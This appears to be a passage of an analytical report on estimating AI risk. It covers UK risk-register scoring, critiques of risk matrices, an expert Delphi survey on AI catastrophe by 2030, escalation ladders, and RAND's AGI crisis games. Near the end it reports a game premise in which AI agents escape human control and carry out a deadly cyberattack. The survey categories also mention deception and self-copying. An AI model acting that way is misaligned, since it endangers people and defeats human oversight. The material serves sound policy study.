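British officials do attach probabilities to their scores. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. It covers 95 risks, eight of which are linked scenarios. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the likelihood bands and the five impact labels. The figures for deaths and cost below come from the previous edition, the *National Risk Register* (2025).

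| Score | Likelihood | Impact | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The deaths and costs in the table are only examples of impact. Officials judge it in seven areas, which also include essential services, security, the environment and public behaviour, and then give one overall score. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a "moderate" risk in the 2026 edition as one with up to 200 deaths and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds, which matches the table.

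Each likelihood band on the British scale covers chances roughly five times as high as the one before. A risk scored 4 is therefore about 25 times as likely as one scored 2, though a reader might guess twice as likely. The highest band starts at only 25% because national emergencies are rare. A British official would give an event with a 15% chance a 4, but a Canadian respondent who divided the range from 0 to 100% into five equal parts would give it a 1.

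Verbal labels for likelihood can mislead as much as numbers. In the guide, the government calls a 5–25% chance of a pandemic "High". But the scale used by British intelligence analysts, printed beside the scores in the 2025 edition, labels the same range "highly unlikely".

Each percentage is the chance that an event happens at least once within a fixed period. That period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for attacks, because attackers' intentions and abilities change faster. Officials put both kinds of risk on the same chart. A cyberattack with a 4% chance over two years scores 3, but if the threat stayed constant, its chance over five years would be nearly 10%, which would score 4.

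Each score applies to the reasonable worst case. Guidance for officials, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), requires a reasonable worst case for every risk. Otherwise one department might submit the mildest version of its risk and another the most severe, and nobody could compare the two risks.

Planners who prepare for a single version of a risk may choose the wrong one. Before 2023, the published pandemic scenario assumed an illness like influenza. Officials had correctly ranked a pandemic among the most serious risks, but they did not prepare for people without symptoms spreading Covid-19 (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, 2026). The government says it now uses several scenarios where one would be too narrow.

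### Public disorder

The register has no entry for AI-driven social breakdown. One of the closest entries is public disorder, which officials scored 3 for likelihood (1–5%) and 2 for impact in the 2025 edition. In the 2023 web edition, the Cabinet Office's *Public disorder* describes the worst case as large-scale disorder with rioting, looting, arson and injuries, starting from several flashpoints in towns and cities. Such disorder might also reduce confidence in the police and government. The Cabinet Office lists long-standing grievances or a single incident as the likely causes, and excludes peaceful protest.

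The likelihood score looks low, given that riots spread through several English cities in 2011 and again in summer 2024. Evidence to the UK Parliament presents the 2024 riots as an illustration of the worst case. After the murders of children in Southport, misinformation helped mobilise people across the country, and large-scale violence broke out in several towns and cities within days.

If the 2011 and 2024 riots both matched the scenario, it has happened twice in about 25 years. That suggests roughly a one-in-three chance of another in any five years, and about 15% even over two years. Two cases are limited evidence, but if the true five-year chance were 5%, the probability of two or more in 25 years would be only about 3%. Officials may have something worse in mind, but the published description gives no threshold for cities, injuries or days of rioting that would show whether they do.

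Officials can also misjudge where disorder will come from. Liberty Investigates' *UK police risk assessment before riots said far-right threat probably 'minimal'* reports that, as late as December 2023, a national police team's separate ranking of threats to public order placed "cultural nationalism" below environmentalism and protests inspired by foreign conflicts. Eight months later, the UK had its worst riots in over a decade.

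The national register depends less on guessing the cause. The Cabinet Office says in its *Risk assessment methodology* that it wants a representative set of risks from which to plan for common consequences, whatever causes them. Riot police and hospital beds are useful whether a crowd is angry about immigration or about losing jobs to software. This approach works less well for prevention, which requires some idea of the cause.

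### AI as a chronic risk, and the 2030 scenarios

Canada's respondents scored AI as though it were a single event, but British officials treat it as a chronic risk, a long-term problem that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The register's matrix shows only acute events, such as a flood or a bombing. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks, including AI, climate change and disinformation. Officials explained in the 2025 register that they use a separate method because estimates of probability and impact work less well for problems that are continuous and spread through many systems.

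This is a sensible way to classify AI's gradual effects, because a percentage chance that AI will "occur" in the next five years would not be useful. A government can instead ask how AI changes the chance of a particular event. Departments must now show how chronic risks interact with acute ones whenever they update the assessment. In the 2026 guide, for example, the government says AI can automate cyberattacks, making them faster and easier to carry out.

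Requiring a likelihood estimate makes less sense for a sudden crisis that starts with an AI system. Mengesha and colleagues object that the government's requirement excludes novel AI crises. But the technology department keeps a separate AI risk register that includes scenarios in which people lose control of AI, according to a minister's February 2026 answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*.

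The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes whole societies, each with its own labour market, politics and level of AI capability, and gives them no probabilities. A risk register entry, by contrast, is a fairly narrow event with a probability over two or five years.

Planners could use the two together by asking how likely each acute event would be in each future. Suppose, with invented figures, that serious disorder has a 3% chance in most futures but a 20% chance in a world like Transformation Economy, where AI replaces many workers, and that such a world has a 10% chance of coming about. The overall chance of disorder is

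(0.03 × 0.9) + (0.20 × 0.1) = 0.047.

That is still within the 1–5% band. Officials could therefore learn that one future made riots nearly seven times as likely and still be correct to leave the score at 3. A minister would need the scenarios to notice the difference and the register to know how much weight to give it.

### Cox's criticisms of risk matrices

The register plots its scores on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Companies, armies and hospitals use similar grids, and many multiply the two scores to rank their risks. The American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox examined the mathematics of these grids in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (*Risk Analysis*, 2008) and found that they can rank risks badly even when filled in correctly.

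His standard of comparison is expected loss, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. An event with a 10% chance of killing 50 people has an expected loss of five deaths. The British government does not publish multiplied scores, but a reader can multiply its bands to see what would happen. The five risks below are invented.

| Risk | Chance | Deaths | Scores | Product | Expected deaths |
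|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 5 | 5 × 1 | 5 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.1% | 2,000 | 1 × 5 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 0.1% | 2,000,000 | 1 × 5 | 5 | 2,000 |
| D | 2% | 50 | 3 × 3 | 9 | 1 |
| E | 0.8% | 900 | 2 × 4 | 8 | 7.2 |

A, B and C have equal products, but C's expected loss is about 1,300 times A's and 1,000 times B's. Cox calls this range compression. The ranking is also wrong in places, because D has the highest product but the lowest expected loss. A department that worked through the list from the highest product down would deal with D first and leave C until the end.

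Part of the trouble comes from multiplying the scores. British likelihood and impact scores both go up by one when the underlying quantity grows roughly fivefold, so adding them approximates expected loss better. All five risks have a sum of 6, and four of them have fairly similar expected losses, between 1 and 7.2 deaths. Adding does not solve the problem for C, because the top impact band has no upper limit. A disaster that kills 2,000 people gets the same impact score as one that kills two million. This is a serious weakness for comparing AI risks, since some of the outcomes that worry researchers would kill far more than 1,000 people.

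Cox also showed that a matrix can be worse than choosing at random when the more likely risks tend to be the less harmful ones. Suppose a matrix scores probability and harm from 0 to 1 and divides each scale in half, making four squares. A risk in the lower half of both scales is rated "low", and a risk in the upper half of only one is rated "medium". Suppose also that probability and harm always add up to 0.75. A risk with a probability of 0.4 and a harm of 0.35 is then "low", with an expected loss of 0.14, while a risk with a probability of 0.6 and a harm of 0.15 is "medium", with an expected loss of 0.09. The same reversal occurs for every pair of low and medium risks, so a manager who always dealt with medium risks first would always choose wrongly. Real risks never follow such an exact rule, but more harmful national emergencies do tend to be less likely, as large floods are less common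 than small ones.

His third criticism, about spending, is that a score doesn't show how much it would cost to reduce a risk and can misrepresent how much a programme has reduced one. A programme that cuts the chance of an attack from 24% to 6% leaves the British score at 4, while one that cuts it from 5.1% to 4.9% lowers the score to 3 and so looks more successful.

When a risk's harm is uncertain, it has no single correct impact score. For example, an accident might kill five people in nine cases out of ten and 2,000 in the tenth. Its most likely impact scores 1, its average impact of about 205 deaths scores 4, and its worst scores 5. British officials score the reasonable worst case, but they still have to decide how bad a version counts as reasonable, and a worse version will usually be less likely.

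### The case for using matrices anyway

Defenders of risk matrices say they are for quickly sorting many problems to decide which need attention first. Building separate mathematical models of 95 national risks would take years, and there is too little evidence to model some of them. A rough grid is enough to separate a 0.1% chance of a minor accident from a 20% chance of a pandemic. According to Hillingdon Resilience Forum's *Hillingdon Multi-Agency Community Risk Register*, London's emergency planners use the city's register in this way, to help direct their work towards higher-rated risks.

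The discussion behind a score may be more useful than the score itself. To place a risk on the British matrix, a department has to write down a scenario, estimate its likelihood as a percentage and defend both to outside experts. Officials also publish their uncertainty, which can be very large. Infosecurity Magazine reports that they rated the likelihood of a widespread digital outage from 1% to over 25%, and its impact from moderate to catastrophic. If deaths matched those impact bands, there would be more than 600 times as many expected deaths at the top of the range as at the bottom. A range that wide is almost useless for ranking risks, but a minister can see from it that the subject needs more study.

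Triage can still go wrong if officials neglect the risks at the bottom of the grid. In the 2025 edition, they gave a failure of the water supply an impact score of 1. A year later, they raised it to 5 after further analysis showed much greater effects on essential services. Scores for AI risks are based on far less experience than scores for water systems, which engineers have run for well over a century.

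Even a correct score may be too imprecise for a spending decision. The £1 billion reserve of emergency IT staff in the earlier example was worth buying if the chance of mass hacking was above 5%. If the reserve would save £50 billion instead of £20 billion, that threshold would fall to 2%. A likelihood score of 3 covers chances from 1% to 5%, so the minister would need a more precise estimate before deciding.

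## A survey of 272 experts on AI catastrophe by 2030

A minister who finds a 1–5% band too wide could ask specialists for percentages instead. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 people who study or manage the dangers of AI for such estimates, and published the average probability of catastrophe by 2030 for each of a long list of AI risks. The highest average was 21.5%. It is hard to say exactly what these figures are probabilities of, even though they look more precise than a score from 1 to 5.

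### How the panel worked

The researchers used the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed at RAND before Helmer worked on cross-impact analysis. The Centre for Future Generations borrowed the method's rounds of comment and revision for its scenarios. In a full Delphi study, the experts are also anonymous, and after each round the organisers show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons behind them. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous professor, and reading other people's reasons can clear up disagreements caused only by misunderstanding a question. A known weakness of the method is that people may drift towards the group's average without having heard a good argument for it.

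The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed them all. The 24 risks ranged from discrimination to AI-enabled weapons. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain. In later rounds the researchers filled in each person's earlier answers in advance, which saved time but also made it easier to keep an answer than to change it.

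For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. The points an expert gave to "catastrophic" are their subjective probability that the risk will cause a catastrophe within five years. Experts did this once assuming "business as usual", where governments and organisations keep their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", where they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The researchers deliberately kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined quite different policies.

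Both sets of answers are therefore conditional probabilities. Someone who quotes 21.5% as the chance of catastrophe by 2030 is assuming that nobody will do anything new. The figure under pragmatic mitigations was 12%. A reader who thinks there is a 60% chance of those mitigations and a 40% chance of business as usual should put the overall chance of catastrophe at (0.6 × 12%) + (0.4 × 21.5%), or about 16%.

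### The main results

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, along with inequality and unemployment.

| Risk | Experts rating it | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
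| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 7% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | Above 10% | 11% |

The 7% for false information comes from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, a news article about the survey. "Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-copying, whether the harm comes from criminals, an AI system with the wrong goals or an accident. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or states racing to release AI before it is safe.

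Four of the 24 risks are especially close to AI-driven social breakdown. Power centralisation is the concentration of power and wealth among those who control AI. Inequality and unemployment covers lost jobs, worse jobs and workers' dependence on their employers. False information covers only errors that AI systems spread inadvertently, because deliberate propaganda has its own category. Loss of consensus reality is personalised misinformation that leaves people without shared facts and weakens social cohesion. The panel put the chance of this last risk causing a catastrophe under pragmatic mitigations between 5% and 10%. When all 272 experts chose up to three risks that worried them most, 21.6% included loss of consensus reality, the same share as for dangerous capabilities. Only weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralisation (23.5%) and deliberate disinformation (22.1%) were chosen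 more often.

Power centralisation, inequality, dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm all stayed above 10% under pragmatic mitigations. One panellist argued that power centralisation is hard to reduce because the companies building AI are also best placed to capture its benefits. That is plausible, but the drop between the two conditions is weak evidence for it because, as Saeri and colleagues point out, a risk with a higher starting probability has more room to fall. For example, dangerous capabilities fell by about 10 percentage points and false information by only 6, but each lost a little under half of its original probability.

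The intervals show roughly how much the average might change if the researchers surveyed a new panel of the same kind of people. They don't account for the possibility that such people, as a group, are too worried or too relaxed. Like the Canadian ratings, the averages hide disagreement, which the authors found was greatest over the chance of catastrophe.

### Whether "catastrophic" is one level

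The researchers defined each level of harm in ten areas, from deaths to privacy. A catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion or more, or civilisation-scale damage, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. An expert could assign points to the top level for any one of these.

A million deaths is worse than a $100 billion loss. Treating them as equivalent values a life at $100,000, whereas American regulators usually value preventing a death at more than $10 million. Saeri and colleagues similarly suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

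The financial threshold is particularly low for a study of job loss. PPC Land quotes a panellist who complained that if 200 graphic designers each lost a year's pay of $50,000, the damage would exceed $1 million, the threshold for a "substantial" loss on the scale. At that rate, two million such workers would lose $100 billion, which counts as a catastrophe. Two million is a little over 1% of the American workforce, and the United States lost more than eight million jobs around the 2008 financial crisis without a breakdown of public order.

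The top financial level starts at $100 billion, less than a thousandth of the world's annual output, but the scale describes it as "economic collapse", so some experts may have pictured a much larger loss. Two experts who agreed about the future could give very different probabilities if one went by the description and the other by the number. The scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The researchers raised the top level's threshold from $10 billion after testers said it was too low, but "severe" still ends at $10 billion.

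The top level also leaves out some events that would count as social breakdown. It includes "societal breakdown" and civil war, but only under the heading of toxic content. A nationwide internet blackout and an authoritarian takeover of one country's democratic institutions both count only as "severe". The chance of AI-driven social breakdown could therefore be higher or lower than the catastrophe figures.

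The survey's purpose was to decide which risks deserve attention first, and a single top level is adequate for that. To estimate the chance of breakdown, the researchers would have needed separate answers for deaths, money and institutions. With ten areas, 24 risks and two conditions, an expert who knew about every risk would have had to fill in 480 distributions instead of 48.

### The chance of at least one catastrophe

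The panel put 18 risks at 10% or more. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely it is that at least one of them leads to catastrophe, and they warn against inferring that this probability must be high.

The figures do set a minimum. Anyone who accepts 21.5% for dangerous capabilities must put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 21.5% or more, since that one would be enough. Suppose instead that the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance. Each would fail to cause a catastrophe with a probability of 0.9, so the chance of at least one would be

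1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85.

The risks are clearly not independent, though. Catastrophes might, for example, be possible only if AI outruns society's defences. If that has a 25% chance, and each of the 18 risks then has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, each risk still has an overall probability of 0.25 × 0.4 = 10%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is only about 25%. The survey's figures are as consistent with this 25% as with the 85%.

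The categories also overlap. If someone used AI to make a biological weapon, the attack could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Competitive dynamics and governance failure are mostly causes of other disasters. For example, a company might rush out an unsafe model, regulators might fail to stop it, and hackers might use it to shut down power grids. That one event could make four of the panel's forecasts come true. This overlap pulls the answer below 85%, but nobody can say how far without knowing how often the experts counted the same imagined catastrophe in more than one category.

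More analysis of the published averages would not give an overall probability of catastrophe, because different groups of experts rated different risks and the averages together do not represent any one person's view. It would have been better to ask the experts directly for the chance that AI causes at least one catastrophe of this kind by September 2030.

### Belief, calibration and the headlines

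In a footnote, Saeri and colleagues say their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They add that 10% is only a reference point for comparing risks, and that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk above or below it.

They have good reasons for caution. The panellists know about AI risks but have no record as forecasters, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, as happened in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. People who worry about AI may also be more likely to join such a panel. The researchers allowed experts to nominate themselves, and of the 826 people they invited directly or through colleagues, only 163 completed the survey.

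The answer format may also have raised the figures. Someone with no idea what to expect might spread 100 points evenly over five levels, which would put 20% on catastrophe. The panel did not simply do this, since its answers differ between risks, but many people are reluctant to give any level zero points. That might help explain why the panel gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe under pragmatic mitigations. Those risks include AI systems working less well for some groups of people, which is unjust but unlikely to kill a million people.

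The paper does not always keep to its own caveat. Elsewhere, it says that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", citing American dam safety guidelines. The comparison works only if the 10% is a fair estimate of how often such catastrophes happen. Engineers can draw on records of past dam failures, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes.

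Most of the publicity repeated the comparison and left out the footnote. A heading on the project's web page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states that 18 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability, although the text below it attributes that figure to the experts' judgement. IDM, an Australian trade publication, began its article with a "very real risk" of international catastrophe.

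PPC Land told readers that the intervals are wide and that the panel may have been unusually alarmed, but it also called the figures "calibrated expert beliefs", the opposite of what the authors say. Nobody can check the figures' calibration before 2030, and even then it will be difficult because the researchers set no criteria for deciding, for example, whether AI caused a loss of $100 billion.

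### Language models as a panel of judges

A Delphi panel is too slow to rate thousands of scenarios. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) instead used a language model to compare how well large numbers of policies might reduce three harms from AI in the news media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. They started with short stories set around 2029, such as one about a journalist who loses her job to AI. A model rewrote each story as though certain policies had become law, then rated the new version so the researchers could see whether it seemed less harmful.

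The model, OpenAI's o3-mini, played a panel of five judges: a venture capitalist, a concerned citizen, a media manager, a foresight analyst and a professor of communication. Each judge scored a story from 1 to 5 for severity (how bad the harm is), magnitude (how many people it affects) and plausibility.

To test the scores, the researchers had 109 Americans rate 18 stories, with each person reading six. They then calculated the correlation between the model's scores and the average human ratings. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.794 for severity, 0.707 for magnitude and 0.616 for plausibility. The model's scores matched the human ratings fairly well for severity and least well for plausibility, the quality closest to likelihood. With only 18 stories, the true correlation for plausibility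 could easily be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

The model was also matching an average of widely differing ratings. In an earlier set of 234 stories, each with six or seven raters, agreement between individuals was only 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The model did worse on stories where raters disagreed more. It may be a reasonable substitute for the average of a large group, but the individual raters had little shared opinion for it to reproduce.

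Even a perfect correlation would not show that the scores were at the right level, because a judge who always scored one point too high would still have a correlation of 1. Barnett and colleagues also tried two of Anthropic's Claude models, which consistently gave lower scores than o3-mini. To compare policies, the researchers needed the difference in scores between the original and rewritten stories, which did not vary significantly between models. But someone who wanted to know how likely a story was would have no way to choose between the models.

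A match with human opinion also doesn't show that the opinion is right. Barnett and colleagues say they measured perceived harm, not actual harm. If readers overrate the plausibility of a vivid story, a model that matches them well will overrate it too. The prompt also steered the plausibility scores by telling the judges that most solid cases deserve a 4 and to give a 3 when they couldn't tell. The researchers had planned to discard policies whose rewritten stories scored below 3, but scores that low occurred less than 0.1% of the time.

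The five judges are also much less independent than five people would be. One model produced all their scores in a single response, so a mistaken assumption about the news industry could affect every judge's scores. Members of a Delphi panel can correct one another because some of them know things the others don't.

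## Escalation ladders from Kahn to RAND's games of AI unrest

The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged how likely each AI risk was to end in catastrophe, but did not describe the steps leading there. Those steps matter to anyone trying to prevent catastrophe, because a crisis can stop at any of them. Nuclear strategists began drawing up escalation ladders for this purpose in the 1960s. RAND, where some of that work started, now runs games about AI crises that worsen in stages, including one that begins with public anger over lost jobs.

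### Kahn's 44 rungs

Herman Kahn studied nuclear war at RAND before co-founding another American think tank, the Hudson Institute, in 1961. He published a 16-step escalation ladder in 1962 and a 44-step one in *On Escalation* (1965). The magazine Prospect connects the longer ladder with the Cuban missile crisis. In 1960 Kahn had written as though leaders would probably lose control of escalation, but in 1962 the American and Soviet governments came through the nuclear crisis step by step.

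*Concepts and Models of Escalation* (Davis and Stan, 1984) reprints Kahn's full ladder, which has seven groups of rungs separated by thresholds.

| Group | Rungs | Example | Threshold above the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcrisis manoeuvring | 1–3 | Ostensible crisis (1) | Don't rock the boat |
| Traditional crises | 4–9 | Show of force (5) | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| Intense crises | 10–20 | Large conventional war (12) | No nuclear use |
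| Bizarre crises | 21–25 | Local nuclear war as a warning (21) | Central sanctuary |
| Exemplary central attacks | 26–31 | Demonstration attack on the enemy's homeland (26) | Central war |
| Military central wars | 32–38 | Formal declaration of general war (32) | City targeting |
| Civilian central wars | 39–44 | Spasm or insensate war (44) | None |

"Central" attacks are those on the superpowers' own territory, and the "central sanctuary" is the immunity that their homelands enjoy until then.

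The lowest rungs are mostly talk. In an ostensible crisis, one or both governments claim that a dispute could turn dangerous, but nobody quite believes them. By rung 12 the two sides are fighting a large war without nuclear weapons. At rung 26 one side sets off a nuclear weapon over an empty desert or mountain top in the other's homeland, to frighten people without killing them. At rung 39 the two sides destroy each other's cities one at a time, and at rung 44 they fire everything. Kahn wrote that the decision-makers can then go home "if they still have homes", in a line quoted by The New York Review of Books.

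Rung 15, "barely nuclear war", is below the threshold for nuclear use even though a nuclear weapon has gone off. Kahn put it there because the explosion is an accident, or the side responsible pretends it was, and the other side can accept that explanation. A threshold in his scheme is a line that both governments recognise, and he thought the line between using and not using nuclear weapons was the clearest one in a war. He also thought it was fragile, because two or three uses would weaken it and governments can rarely restore a convention once they have broken it.

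### What Kahn claimed for the ladder

Kahn offered the ladder as a way to list a strategist's options and study how crises grow or fade, not as a prediction. In passages collected by the Hudson Institute, he calls it a "methodological device" and says that many paths lead from a minor crisis to all-out war, but countries need not follow any of them to the end. He also admits that "no one really knows" how likely things are to go wrong.

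Kahn argued that the upper rungs matter even if nobody climbs to them, because fear of them affects how governments bargain lower down. The Harvard Crimson (1965) similarly concluded in its review of his book that the danger of nuclear war leads countries to rely on threats instead of force.

Kahn thought a department store was as good a comparison for escalation as a ladder. In his text, which the Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder* reproduces, a lift stops at seven floors, each offering leaders several options of varying intensity. He also wrote that two powers in a crisis would rarely climb the ladder in order, since circumstances could make them skip rungs.

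Countries could also move down the ladder. Kahn considered this harder than moving up, because one aggressive country can start a quarrel but an agreement usually takes two. De-escalation is not always friendly. After the fall of France in 1940, Hitler avoided provoking the British because he hoped they would become less willing to continue the war.

Kahn believed that discussing such steps had changed people's minds. In 1965 he reported asking audiences what the American president would do if a Soviet strike destroyed New York. Almost nobody expected an all-out counterattack, and most suggested that the president use the hot line to Moscow. Kahn was sure that five years earlier large majorities would have chosen some kind of massive response. This is only one lecturer's impression, and the hot line did not exist until 1963. But it illustrates the practical case for a ladder, that leaders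 who can think only of surrender and all-out war may choose all-out war.

### Whether both sides see the same rungs

Two governments can use an escalation ladder to limit a conflict only if they roughly agree on where its rungs are. Kahn knew that his ladder might not meet this condition. In 1962 he admitted to the "besetting sin" of American analysts, which was to attribute to the Soviets military behaviour that might make sense only to Americans. Two decades later, Davis and Stan, who were preparing rules for computerised war games at RAND, complained that Kahn and most of his readers had kept using the ladders without worrying that the Soviets might think differently.

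Their own study of Soviet military writing suggested that the difference was large. NATO planned to respond to an attack in limited steps, each giving the enemy a chance to back down, whereas Soviet doctrine favoured decisive action once a major war had begun. Soviet planners also seemed to regard chemical weapons as a tactical choice rather than a step comparable to using nuclear weapons.

One such misreading happened in Bosnia in 1995, when NATO planners chose cruise missiles to attack an air-defence site simply because they suited the job, but Serb leaders took the missiles' first use as a major escalation. Even allies can disagree about how escalatory a step is. The Strategy Bridge's *Reconstructing the Ladder* describes the American proposal in 2022 for a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Its supporters presented it as a low-risk humanitarian measure, but NATO leaders rejected it because they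 doubted they could control the resulting escalation.

Davis and Stan also objected that a ladder measures only how violent a conflict is, not where the fighting is or how fast events are moving. It encourages people to imagine opponents climbing one rung at a time, although Kahn had warned against this. It also treats coming back down to a level the same as reaching it for the first time, although two armies that had exchanged nuclear strikes would probably not fight a conventional war as they had before. They preferred a grid with levels of violence down the side and regions across the top, on which an analyst could mark every kind of fighting under way in each region.

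The blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) objected that Cold War writing on escalation relied heavily on rational choice, which might be scarce once somebody had used a nuclear weapon. Kahn had anticipated this criticism in a chapter on the defects of the ladder metaphor.

A ladder is also easy to fit to events afterwards. An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review compared Kahn's rungs with the approach to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and the first months of the war, and found a close parallel. But the ladder has 44 rungs and some can be skipped, so a writer could probably find a parallel in most wars.

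Agreeing on the rungs would be even harder for social unrest. Everyone can tell when a nuclear weapon has destroyed a city, but an online call to burn down a data centre might be a joke, a crime or part of a foreign campaign. The police, a trade union and a foreign government could each interpret it differently.

### The arithmetic of six steps

Suppose an analyst draws a six-step ladder for AI unrest that starts from a wave of layoffs. The steps are mass protests, strikes, sabotage of data centres, deadly clashes, troops on the streets and, finally, a city that the government no longer controls. Suppose also that each step has a probability of 0.8 once the one before it has happened. The probability of reaching the top is

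0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26.

Each step is likely to follow the last, but the crisis stops before the end about three times in four. It has a 51% chance of reaching sabotage. These figures assume the layoffs happen, so if the layoffs have a 10% chance, the whole sequence has only a 2.6% chance.

The top is still the single most likely place for this crisis to end. The crisis has a 20% chance of ending before the first step, a 16% chance of ending after protests alone, and a smaller chance of stopping at each later step. A novelist who picked the most likely ending would therefore choose the climax, even though the crisis stops before the top about three times in four.

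Small changes to the estimates make a large difference to the chance of reaching the top of the ladder. If each of six steps has a probability of 0.9, that chance is 53%. If each has a probability of 0.7, it is 12%. It would be hard to tell from reading a story whether one of its steps deserves 0.7 or 0.9.

The calculated chance of reaching the top of a ladder also depends on how many steps the author describes. Kahn's shorter ladder has 14 moves from its first rung to all-out war, and his longer one has 43. If every move had a probability of 0.9, the chance of all-out war would be 23% on the first ladder and 1% on the second. Dividing the same path into smaller steps does not change the real risk, so each step should have a higher conditional probability.

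### The multiple-stage fallacy

The conjunction rule keeps people from believing a detailed story too readily, but careless use of it can lead them to underestimate an outcome's probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People commit it when they divide an outcome into many stages, underestimate the chance of each stage given the earlier ones, ignore other routes to the same outcome, and multiply their estimates into a figure that is too low.

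Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* cites the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 argument that Donald Trump would have to survive six stages to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance of surviving each one, or less than 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had survived four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of surviving the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the nomination, which he did.

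Silver's low starting figure may have been reasonable, since the result surprised many people. The clearer mistake was in his estimates for the later stages, which should have been higher because a candidate who keeps winning against expectations is probably stronger than forecasters thought. Silver certainly knew about conditional probabilities, but people find it hard to revise their views as much for an imagined surprise as for a real one. He also included a contested party convention as the sixth stage, which Trump avoided by winning enough delegates beforehand.

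The same mistake is possible with the ladder of unrest. Suppose that half of all countries are fragile, with a probability of 0.95 at each step, and the other half are sturdy, with a probability of 0.65. An analyst who doesn't know which kind of country she is looking at would be right to give the first step a probability of 0.8. If she used 0.8 for all six steps, she would get 26% again. But the correct answer is

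(0.5 × 0.95⁶) + (0.5 × 0.65⁶) ≈ 0.41.

A country that has already gone through five steps is probably fragile, so the sixth step has a probability of about 0.91. If one in ten of the crises that stall on the ladder reaches the same end another way, such as through a disputed election, the overall probability rises to about 46%.

Yudkowsky's advice never to use this style of reasoning goes too far, because multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically correct, and people who refuse to do it have little protection against a gripping story that needs six things to go wrong. The analyst could instead estimate the probability of each later step as if she had just seen the earlier ones happen, look for other routes to the outcome, and compare the product with a direct estimate of the outcome's probability. The direct estimate is a check on the search for other routes, since someone who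 lists enough routes and gives each a modest probability can make almost any disaster look likely.

### RAND's Day After games

RAND's Day After AGI games avoid these calculations by starting after a crisis has begun. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, though definitions vary. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has run hundreds of such simulations. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten games with 119 participants about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus.

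In the games described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), 10 to 16 people meet for two hours and need no preparation. They usually play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president, while a facilitator plays the national security advisor. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's.

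In the first turn, an expert briefs the players and they discuss what to recommend. In the second, the crisis changes, "usually for the worse", and they reconsider. Note-takers record what the players most needed to know, what capabilities they lacked and what plans they wished already existed.

The Robot Insurgency game, which the team ran four times in 2025, begins after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible until a week later in game time, when the players learn that AI agents acted on their own. Before then, the players' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected. If China was to blame, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for further Chinese moves, for example near Taiwan. If an AI system had escaped human control, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. The United States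 could hardly do both at once. The players found some measures worth taking in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attack might have compromised.

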